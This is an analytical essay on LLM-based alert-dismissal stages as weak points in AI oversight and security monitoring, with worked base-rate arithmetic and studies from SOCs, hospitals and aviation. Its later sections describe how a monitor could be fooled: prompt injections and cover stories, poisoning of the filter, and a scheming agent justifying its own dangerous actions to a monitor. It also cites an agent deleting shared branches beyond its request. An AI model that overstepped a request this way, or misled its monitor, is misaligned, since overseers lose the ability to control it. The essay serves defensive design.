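# False-Positive Suppression as an Attack Surface in AI Oversight

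## How a second step that dismisses false alarms works

False-positive suppression means reviewing alarms and discarding those that concern nothing harmful. Hospitals do this, as do corporate network security teams and, more recently, developers who monitor AI agents. They need it because an alarm set to miss very little also goes off for many harmless events. The usual remedy has two steps. A detector scans all activity and raises an alert on anything that might be harmful. A dismissal stage then reviews only the alerts and closes those it judges false, removing them from the queue so that no person sees them. For a long time, the dismissal stage was a person or a list of exceptions that a person kept. Now it is often a large language model, which reads the evidence attached to each alert and returns a verdict.

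In computer security, an attack surface is any part of a system that an adversary can act on. The dismissal stage is part of the attack surface because an adversary who gets it to close a real alert no longer has to evade the detector. People disagree about how easily this can happen and, if it can, who should have the authority to close alerts. Much of the disagreement depends on how the errors of the two steps combine.

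Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, carries out software tasks by running commands on a user's computer. In its original setting, it asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests and gave them less and less attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier approves the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this setting is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

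Fixed rules first allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. All other actions go to the classifier. The detector is a fast model call that returns yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second call examines the same material and reasons at length about whether the flag is right.

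An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows what the second call has to judge. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a parallel version of a code base. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by name and issued a command to delete them. It is easy to flag a deletion on a shared server but harder to tell whether the user's request covered it, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the second call upholds the flag, the agent receives a refusal and must look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops and consults the user. If the second call closes the flag, the command runs at once and the user gets no warning. Closing an alert in auto mode therefore permits the action, whereas a network security team that wrongly closes an alert may still find the traces in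 its logs a month later.

Other developers use more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human response. Security operations centres, the teams that receive and investigate an organisation's security alerts, also separate finding from sorting. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of sorting alone. It defines an alert filter as a function that either passes or suppresses each alert, without changing the detector.

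### The base-rate problem

Judging such a system requires four measures that are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the system catches. A false positive is an alert on a harmless action, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that trigger one. Precision is the share of alerts that flag harmful actions. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. If harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can still raise alerts that are nearly all false.

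Ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies the idea to computer security, beginning with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing 10,000 people picks out the one who is sick and about a hundred who are not, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

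The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. With b for the base rate, r for the detector's recall and f for its false-positive rate,

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson applied it to a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. If every event spans ten records, there are 100,000 events a day, and the base rate of intrusions is 0.00002. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 has a precision of 66%, meaning that 66% of its alerts are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision drops to 58%. If it catches them all but its false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day beside two real ones, and precision falls to around 2%, "by which time," Axelsson writes, "no one will care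 less when the alarm goes off." The false-positive rate affects precision more than recall does because harmless events outnumber intrusions by about 50,000 to one.

Axelsson's installation was hypothetical, but later measurements support its proportions. Ndichu and colleagues cite telemetry from one large security operations centre in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Because this figure is a share of alerts, it is both the detector's precision and the base rate for the dismissal stage. At one real alert in 10,000, a stage that closed everything unread would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy is a nearly worthless measure of a dismissal stage. The measure that matters is the share of real alerts it closes. Ndichu and colleagues therefore define the design problem as suppressing at least a target share of all alerts while suppressing as few malicious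 ones as possible. They treat the two errors as very unequal, since a false alert that gets through takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a suppressed attack can do unlimited damage to the organisation. They report that production systems typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of malicious alerts.

### Two steps in series

Let k stand for the share of real alerts that the dismissal stage keeps open, and g for the share of false alerts that it keeps open. An ideal stage would have k = 1 and g = 0. An action ends up in front of a person only if the detector flags it and the dismissal stage keeps the flag, so the rates multiply:

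recall of the whole = r × k

false-positive rate of the whole = f × g

The system's recall cannot exceed the detector's, because k, the share of real alerts that the dismissal step keeps, cannot exceed 1. The dismissal step sees only flagged items, so it cannot recover what the detector missed, and each real alert it wrongly dismisses lowers the system's recall. The system's recall also cannot exceed k, however good the detector is. If the dismissal step keeps only 30% of real alerts, even a perfect detector leaves the system with a recall of 0.3.

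The dismissal stage can indirectly improve recall. Without it, a team that can read only a few thousand alerts a day must set its detector to a high threshold, and so miss more real cases. If a second step clears the false alarms, the team can use a much more sensitive setting. Anthropic similarly tuned its first stage to catch more than the second stage would catch alone, and accepted the extra false positives.

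Readers can calculate k and g from its published error rates. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, so the second stage closed about 95% of the false flags. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, so the second stage kept about 89% of the true flags. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the system, it kept about 96%. The 89% is based on very few cases, because the difference between 6.6% and 17% of 52 actions is only five or six actions. It still shows the usual trade-off, in which the system gives up some real catches to remove nearly all the false ones.

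Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, put the same bargain in terms of likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a step is the probability that it fires on a real case divided by the probability that it fires on a harmless one: r/f for the detector, k/g for the dismissal stage. Write the base rate as odds, b/(1 − b). Then

odds that an open alert is real = base odds × (r/f) × (k/g)

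The paper's example comes from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, where an automatic scorer decides which attacks worked. A simple scorer that looks for telltale phrases flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, a ratio of 3. If 5% of attempts succeed, its precision, the share of reported successes that are real, is about 14%. A second judge that flags 85% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones has a ratio of 8.5, and the combined ratio of 25.5 raises precision to 57%. In 1,000 attempts, the scorer passes 330, of which 45 are real successes, and the judge then removes about 256 of the 285 false ones. By the same arithmetic, the judge also discards about seven of the 45 real ones, which lowers recall, the share of all real successes that are reported, from 0.90 to 0.77. The paper makes clear that these are predictions from assumed rates,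 not measurements from a running system.

### When both steps err on the same inputs

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the steps err independently, meaning that the dismissal stage is no more or less likely to be wrong about an action when the detector was wrong about it. Noumi and colleagues argue that practice often violates this condition. Two steps built on one family of models tend to err on the same inputs, and the more often the second repeats the first, the closer its likelihood ratio comes to 1, at which point it adds no information. For example, a dismissal stage that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones has a ratio of 18. If it copies the detector's verdict on half of all alerts, it keeps 95% of the real alerts and 52.5% of the false ones, and its ratio falls to about 1.8.

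The paper concludes from this that "Two prompts to the same underlying model are not a cascade". Anthropic's figures suggest that this is too strong. Both stages of auto mode receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, yet the second keeps 89% of true flags and under 5% of false ones, so a true flag is nearly 19 times as likely to be kept as a false one. Letting the second stage reason before answering seems to have made its errors different enough from the first stage's to clear false alarms. Using a different model or a different kind of evidence may still be good advice for other reasons, especially where somebody is trying to mislead both stages at once.

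Surprisingly, errors that the dismissal stage shares with the detector do not lower recall. A dismissal stage that copies the detector's judgments dismisses no alerts, so it removes no false alarms and no real detections. Recall falls when the stage wrongly dismisses alerts that the detector correctly raised.

The recall formula, r × k, does not assume independence, provided that k is measured on real alerts that the detector raised. If developers measure k on another collection, such as a public set of well-known attacks, the product will be wrong if those attacks are easier or harder to recognise than the ones that trigger the detector. More seriously, k depends on who is behind the alerts. A value measured on attackers who ignored the dismissal stage does not predict how that stage will perform against attackers who target it.

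### A worked example

If a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 100 of them are harmful, the base rate is 0.01%. A detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 5% would raise 95 true alerts and about 50,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alert in 530 would be real. If each alert took five minutes to read, the company would need more than 500 people working eight-hour days to read them all.

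The dismissal stage keeps 90% of the true alerts and closes 95% of the false ones, which is close to what Anthropic's measurements imply. About 86 true and 2,500 false alerts remain, so one open alert in 30 is now real, and about 27 people could read them all. But the stage also closes the alerts for nine or ten harmful actions a day, so no one will see those actions even though the detector found them.

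Now suppose that a single adversary is responsible for all 100 harmful actions and finds a way to cut the share of its alerts that stay open from 90% to 30%. The detector and the treatment of harmless actions do not change.

| Per day | Ordinary attacks | Attacks aimed at the dismissal stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 |
| True alerts raised by the detector | 95 | 95 |
| False alerts raised by the detector | 49,995 | 49,995 |
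| True alerts left open | 85.5 | 28.5 |
| False alerts left open | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| All alerts closed | 47,505 | 47,562 |
| Recall of the whole system | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Precision of the open alerts | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The system has lost two thirds of its protection, but the daily number of closures has risen by only 57, or about 0.1%. Even if harmless actions set off alerts at random and at a constant rate, that number would vary by about 200 in either direction. The count of open alerts is a little more sensitive, since it falls by about 2%, but that is also roughly a normal day's variation. Averaging over a month would reduce the random variation, but it would help only if the company's harmless work stayed steady to within 2%, which is rare at a busy company.

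Someone tracking confirmed attacks would see them drop from 86 a day to 29, but without other information could not tell whether the filter was failing or the attackers were attacking less. The drop would be far smaller if the adversary were one of many. If it were responsible for ten of the 100 harmful actions each day, it would still get seven of them past the system, but overall recall would fall only from 0.86 to 0.80.

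### Closed alerts and lost cases

The example counts each harmful action as a separate event with a single alert, but attacks on company networks rarely work that way. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. There, an attacker may begin with a stolen login session, use it to get a credential for the production systems, and end by running a program that reads data it isn't authorized to read. Each step leaves traces in a different log and may raise its own alert. The pipeline merges weak signals about the same person, device or service into alerts. A language model then receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. In the basic version, a verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the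 alert.

Canale separately counts the attack alerts that the model closes and the lost cases, which are attacks that the detector found but that have no open alert left after dismissal. Other evaluations can easily conflate the two, but only a lost case hides an attack from the analysts. If an intrusion raises three alerts and the model closes two, an analyst who opens the third still has a lead, especially because Canale groups all alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours into a single file.

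The gap between the share of alerts closed and the share of cases lost depends on whether the verdicts are independent. Suppose the model closes 10% of real alerts. If the verdicts are independent, an attack that raises three alerts will have all of them closed about once in a thousand times. At a closing rate of 70%, the rate in the targeted example, this will happen about a third of the time. But alerts from one attack share an author, and often share evidence. If the same misleading explanation appears in all three, the verdicts will tend to agree, and the chance of losing the case rises towards 70%. An evaluation that reports only closed alerts may therefore make a filter look worse than it is against clumsy attackers who raise many alerts, and it gives little idea of how the filter performs against a careful attacker. For AI agents, the distinction matters less when a single command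 does all the damage, because closing one alert then loses the case.

### Who might want an alert closed

The oldest version of the problem involved human guards. Axelsson mentions advice, known in security circles since at least 1948, that an intruder should enter an alarmed building during normal working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms will pay little attention to another. If a language model replaces the guard, three kinds of adversary could try to lower k for the alerts that concern them, and none of them needs to tamper with the detector.

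Intruders can influence the filter without having access to it, because they choose the names of their files, the text of their messages and the descriptions of the jobs they start. An alert may pass any of these to the model that judges it. This text can contain a prompt injection, which is written to steer the model that reads it, or a cover story, which is a plausible innocent explanation that the model takes as evidence. Cover stories are harder to guard against by rule because harmless alerts also come with innocent explanations, and a dismissal stage that ignored all such explanations could hardly tell false alarms from real ones. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's tools from what its classifier reads, since hostile text enters mainly through them. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up the number of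 a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

Corrupting the filter itself takes more access or more patience. An insider or a supplier might tamper with the model's training examples, its standing instructions, or its list of exceptions. Axelsson described a related attack on systems that learn what is normal for each user, in which an attacker gradually introduces odd behaviour until the system accepts it as routine. An attacker who corrupts the filter can in principle make it wrongly dismiss only one class of alert, in which case tests on ordinary attacks would not reveal the problem.

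When the monitored activity comes from an AI agent, the agent itself may also be an adversary. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. Two are innocent, overeagerness and honest mistakes. The third is that text planted by an outsider has hijacked the agent. The fourth is that the model is misaligned and has a goal of its own, which researchers call scheming if the model pursues that goal covertly while appearing to comply. Such an agent writes both the action and its justification. Anthropic's classifier therefore reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because a persuasive agent could otherwise convince it that a dangerous action is fine. The agent and the filter may also be closely related models. When Anthropic described auto mode, the classifier that monitored Claude was itself a Claude model.

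Designers disagree about how much authority the model should have in these conditions. Some think a capable model should close alerts on its own. They argue that people who face many alerts, most of them false, develop alert fatigue, which means they pay less attention and respond less, and so would miss more than the model does. Others would let the model close only the alerts that a closing policy allows. This policy is a fixed rule outside the model, and it sends all other alerts to people whatever the model's verdict. The most cautious designers would let the model sort, summarise and recommend, but would require a person to make any decision to close an alert.

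## The view that models should close alerts on their own

People who would let a model close alerts without review argue that analysts don't have time to read them all. A company can add detectors quickly, but each alert still takes an analyst several minutes, and an unread alert provides no protection. Supporters therefore compare the model with the current queue, where real alerts already go unread, rather than with an ideal analyst who reads everything. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols, who runs the security business of the software company Elastic, describes a security operations centre (SOC) in which AI agents investigate alerts first and people see only confirmed attacks. Nichols complains that companies now hire detectives and use them as "beat cops writing traffic tickets all day long". Elastic sells software for this purpose, so the interview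 is evidence that the industry holds this view, but not that the view is right.

### What an unread queue costs

In the worked example, the filter left a queue that 27 analysts could read. Without it, they could read about 2,590 of the day's 50,090 alerts, or 5%. If they chose those at random, they would find five real alerts. With the filter, they see 86. Even when an adversary targets it, they see 28 or 29, nearly six times as many as without the filter.

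The general condition is short. Let c be the share of alerts that the staff can read without a filter, and suppose that they can finish the queue that the filter leaves. If they choose at random and judge equally well either way, the filter raises the number of attacks they find whenever

k > c

where k is again the share of real alerts that the filter keeps. A team that reads half its alerts gains from any model that keeps more than half of the real ones. A team that already reads every alert saves time but can only lose attacks.

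Many teams are far from reading every alert. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and treat a high rate as one sign of alert fatigue. Fuchs wrote in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (March 2026) that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that nearly half of all alerts in many organisations go uninvestigated. Fuchs also cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace.

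If analysts can tell from an alert's title that it deserves attention, they are not choosing at random. They will find more than a share c of the attacks, and the model has to beat that higher figure. But their shortcuts are often crude. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. Such a team already has a dismissal stage, but probably nobody has measured how well it works.

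This arithmetic is a clearer argument for ranking alerts than for closing them. A model that only ranked the queue could put the same 2,590 alerts at the top and leave the other 47,500 below for anyone with time to review them. Defenders of automatic closing need a further reason to hide the rest, and they cite research on how people behave when most of the alerts they see are false.

### Alarm load and response in hospitals

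Hospitals have measured this the longest. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, or about 1,250 a day for each occupied bed. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

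Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms, all for heart rhythm disturbances, against the stored traces and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of the 12,671. That patient's limb electrodes gave a weak signal, and the monitor's algorithm made too little use of a chest electrode that gave a better signal. Another patient, who had a persistent irregular heartbeat, set off 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because a heart rate of 130 to 135 kept crossing a limit of 130 that staff could have raised. Drew and colleagues therefore recommend better algorithms and settings, which would prevent false alarms and leave fewer for any second step to close.

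Even correct alarms often needed no treatment. The team confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

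Other hospitals report roughly similar alarm loads. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that counted about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, over 80% of which required no intervention. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that hospitalised children outside intensive care generate up to 152 alarms a day, and that as few as 1% of those are clinically important.

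Showing that such loads slow people down is harder. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly identified the patient's state and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 87.1% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99.0% on a general ward were nonactionable. When a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared this delay with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

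| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median delay was ten times longer under the heaviest load than under the lightest. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The pattern fits alarm fatigue, though Bonafide and colleagues do not claim that fatigue caused it. The heaviest category in intensive care contained only 27 alarms, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse busy with one patient may answer another's alarms late and let them pile up, so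 the delay may cause the accumulation of alarms rather than result from it.

In a larger study by Bonafide's team, however, nurses were slow to answer most alarms but quick to answer the critical ones. The researchers analysed video of 38 nurses caring for 100 patients, HealthDay reports, and judged 50 of 11,745 alarms critical. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average, while half of all alarms waited 10.4 minutes or more. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, which quotes Bonafide's suggestion that years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than the last two hours. The 2019 observations on the paediatric ward also suggest that nurses were selective. Over 61 hours, nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, Becker's Hospital Review reports, most often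 because the context was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already with the child.

This evidence can be used both for and against automatic closing. The nurses acted as a dismissal stage, and apparently a good one for critical alarms. But they had help that a SOC analyst usually lacks. They could often judge urgency from the type of alarm, and a glance through a door could be enough to decide whether to respond.

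Experimental evidence also suggests that removing alarms helps. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward, where they did other tasks while a monitor sounded alarms. One group of 15 faced 18 alarms, eight of which required action. The other group faced 11, because the researchers had removed seven that required no action. The share of alarms that participants addressed was 86.7% in the second group, up from 68.9% in the first, and the share they handled wrongly was 2.6%, down from 9.5%.

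The higher response rate is less impressive than it looks. Participants dealt with about 12 alarms in the long list and nine or ten in the short one, and the percentages pool actionable alarms with the rest. The rate could therefore rise even if both groups answered the same number of important alarms. The drop in errors is better evidence, but the researchers knew in advance which alarms were safe to remove. They therefore tested a filter with k equal to 1, which no deployed model is guaranteed to achieve.

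### What "99% false positives" measures

The most quoted figure in security is 99%, from the title of a paper by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022). *99% False Positives* surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The figure is one lead analyst's estimate from experience at one centre, rather than a count. The analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Survey respondents who gave proportions differed widely. One reported a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200.

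Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the alarms behind the 99% figure were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly finds what it was looking for but the activity is legitimate. Interviewees distinguished these from false alarms, where no security event has taken place. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will fire all day in a company that knowingly runs outdated Java. One analyst had a customer who apparently sold fold-down tables, and each order for a "drop table" set off an alarm because the same words form a command that deletes part of a database. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often detection tools malfunction. Benign triggers still count as false positives in the sense used here, because the activity is harmless.

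The distinction matters for automatic closing because a sharper detector can't remove a benign trigger, which is an event it was right to detect. Somebody has to know that the company tolerates old software or sells furniture, and a language model with access to the company's records can check such facts for thousands of alerts at once. That is a good reason to use a model in the second step. But the step is delicate because a benign trigger, as one interviewee observed, looks just as particular malware would, so the verdict depends more on the surrounding explanation than on the event.

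A count from a working centre gives a better sense of scale than the 99% figure. Yang (2024) presented data from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose monitoring software raised 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022. That is about 63,000 a day, more than any staff could read, however attentive. The centre's records of true attacks contain 227 incident reports over two decades, or around one a month.

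Alahmadi and colleagues open with a case that defenders of automation often have in mind. In 2013 attackers planted software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new $1.6 million detection system caught the software. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing, perhaps because its members had learned to distrust such alerts. Target's security staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious file automatically. It is unknown whether a model would have kept the alert open.

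The surveyed practitioners complained about too many alerts but did not favour full automation. Of the 20, 18 agreed that detection and first analysis need a human. They answered before today's language models existed, so their opinion is weak evidence about what those models can do.

### The cry-wolf effect

Defenders of this view often make a stronger claim than that reviewers lack time. They cite the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alerts or respond to them late because so many earlier ones were false. If the effect is universal, a human reviewing a noisy queue offers little protection even with unlimited time.

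Air traffic controllers receive an automatic conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined flight tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 such alerts. They found that 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as expected, since false alerts need no response. The team found no evidence that these controllers failed to respond to true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The team's companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports similar results from 497 alerts at five facilities.

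Laboratory results differ. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots perform a task that resembled flying while a system alerted them to nearby traffic. When the system gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the flying task. Ignoring the alerts freed attention for that task, so part of what looks like fatigue may be a sensible response to unreliable alerts.

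Two differences between controllers and SOC analysts probably explain why controllers resisted the effect. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar and can form their own judgement before an alert, whereas a SOC analyst often learns of an event only from the alert. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied on alerts more when two flight paths were hard to visualise. Controllers also saw a much higher proportion of true alerts. Only 45% of their alerts were false, whereas in the worked example one alert in 530 is real, so an analyst could work for days without seeing a real one.

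Aviation does have noisier systems. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route sectors and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) records 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of a West African control centre. Experts classed 313 of them as false. A controller could still examine every alert, since there was only about one a day, so a high proportion of false alerts need not make a queue too long to review.

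False alerts make people miss true ones in some settings but not others, depending on how rare true alerts are and whether people have another way of seeing the danger. Both conditions seem to make the effect likely in SOC work, but that is an inference from other occupations. The capacity argument does not depend on this inference, because it holds even for analysts who never tire.

### The phishing triage trial

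Direct evidence on security analysts is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues found that little of the research on alert screening comes from production use or the field. One of the few randomised experiments is Microsoft's test of an AI agent it sells, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Employees report emails they suspect are phishing, and most turn out to be harmless. In this setting, the employees serve as the detector and the agent as the dismissal stage.

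Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails, one at a time, as malicious or not, using screenshots, message text, lists of links and attachments that the researchers had made safe. The 52 analysts in the control group received the emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. For the 56 in the "Aware" group, the emails that the agent had judged malicious came first, and every email came with the agent's verdict and a short justification. The 59 in the "Blind" group received the emails in the same order as the "Aware" group but didn't know that an agent had arranged them. Analysts who worked in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

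The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts found 11 malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to learn what analysts do when the agent is wrong. Each queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one malicious email marked "not malicious", and one harmless email marked "malicious". For each malicious email marked "not malicious", Bono took a justification from a similar harmless message and checked that no detail obviously contradicted the email. The planted mistakes gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The Aware group learned in advance that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.

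In the commercial product, the agent closes mail it judges harmless and analysts never see it, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. The trial did not run this protocol directly, because the Aware group read the whole queue. Bono calculated its effect afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on mail the agent had flagged with the agent's verdicts on the rest. The main outcome was the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identified per minute, relative to the control group.

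| Share of mail that is malicious | Agent's precision and recall | True positives per analyst minute, relative to control | Part of the gain due to closing harmless mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Much of this gain comes from the make-up of the queue. If 11.8% of reported mail is malicious, an analyst opens between eight and nine messages for each malicious one, whereas with a perfect filter every message they open would be malicious. Bono used the Blind group to separate the effect of the shorter queue from that of the agent's verdicts and explanations, which contributed the remaining 13% to 22%. The gain grows as the malicious share shrinks, so it should be greatest in the sparse queues that most SOCs face.

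However, the outcome measure leaves out the agent's recall. Bono's formula for the filtered queue includes the agent's precision, the analysts' accuracy on real attacks and the time they take. An agent that closed half of all phishing emails without an analyst seeing them could therefore score as well per minute as one that closed none, as long as enough mail remained to fill the analysts' day.

Bono reports recall separately. Analysts working alone recognised 79% of malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they called malicious were. With a perfect agent and resolve-benign, recall rose to 88% and precision to 100%, and the F1 score, which combines the two, was 77% higher than in the control group. With an agent of 80% precision and recall, the combined system caught 70% of malicious emails. This matches the multiplication rule, because if the agent passes on 80% of malicious emails and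 analysts confirm 88% of those, the system catches 0.80 × 0.88, or 0.70.

After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that recall fell by four percentage points, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data support only the claim that a trial of this size could not detect a loss, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. Bono had asked at the outset whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work, and the adjusted estimate falls just outside that range.

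### Why show analysts mail that the agent calls harmless?

The trial also provides the missing reason to close alerts rather than only rank them. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, and they were no more inclined to accept a wrong "malicious" verdict. But they were much less careful with "not malicious" verdicts. Each queue contained one malicious email that Bono had planted with a false "not malicious" verdict. Control analysts, who didn't see the verdict, missed 17% of these emails (about nine of 52), while analysts who saw it missed 46% (about 26 of 56).

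Bono argues from this that showing people the "harmless" pile adds little, because they tend to agree with the agent. The detection figures support this. In a 25-email queue, the first five messages contain four attacks, of which Aware analysts find about three and a half. The other 20 contain one attack, which they find about half the time. Those 20 messages are four fifths of the queue but account for only about an eighth of the attacks the analysts find. If the share of malicious emails were the same as in Microsoft's own sample, an agent with the same error rates would miss one attack in about every 37 messages it called harmless.

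Reading the agent's "harmless" pile looks more valuable when judged by the attacks it catches. The Aware analysts caught 54% of the planted misses, while under resolve-benign nobody reads that mail, so nobody catches any. If the agent wrongly clears 20% of malicious mail, reading the pile would raise the whole system's recall from 70% to about 81%. Readers who didn't know the agent's verdict might do better. The control group caught 83% of the same emails, though partly through general suspicion, since it also called about a third of the harmless mail malicious. The result supports hiding the verdict from a second reader at least as well as it supports hiding the mail from analysts.

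A defender of automatic closing can answer that these extra catches take most of an analyst's day, and that few organisations would pay for them. Bono argues that before such agents, many organisations may have found too few attacks per hour to give reported phishing serious attention. For them the alternative to automatic closing is an unread mailbox, with c close to zero, so almost any filter is an improvement. Unaided analysts in the trial missed a fifth of malicious emails, about the same share as the agent misses in Microsoft's large samples, so careful human review is not a perfect standard either.

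The trial used ordinary mail, and nobody in it was trying to obtain the "harmless" verdict. The malicious emails came from a random sample of employees' reports, and Bono decided which of them the agent would seem to miss. An attacker who found a kind of message that the agent reliably clears could send only that kind, and none of it would reach a human reviewer. Reviewers could still find many true positives per minute in everyone else's mail. Bono also works for Microsoft and was evaluating the company's product on its own mail, with only 11 distinct malicious emails. An independent trial with hostile senders would be a much harder test.

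The capacity argument still partly holds, since a filter that keeps 30% of an adversary's alerts beats a team that reads 5% of them. But it assumes that all attacks matter equally. A filter that catches dozens of routine phishing attempts but misses the one intrusion a skilled adversary designed to get past it may leave a company worse off than a tired analyst who catches fewer attacks but misses them more or less at random. Analysts also differ, so a message that fools one may not fool another, whereas every customer of a widely sold model may share the same blind spot. How much these concerns matter depends on how easily someone can deliberately lower k, which Bono's trial did not measure.

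## The view that models should close alerts only within fixed limits

A middle position lets the model judge alerts, but a closing policy outside the model determines which of its verdicts take effect. Canale summarizes this as "the model proposes, the policy disposes". Proponents of this view accept that language models are good at clearing false alarms, but they want a guarantee that still holds after somebody learns how to obtain the "harmless" verdict.

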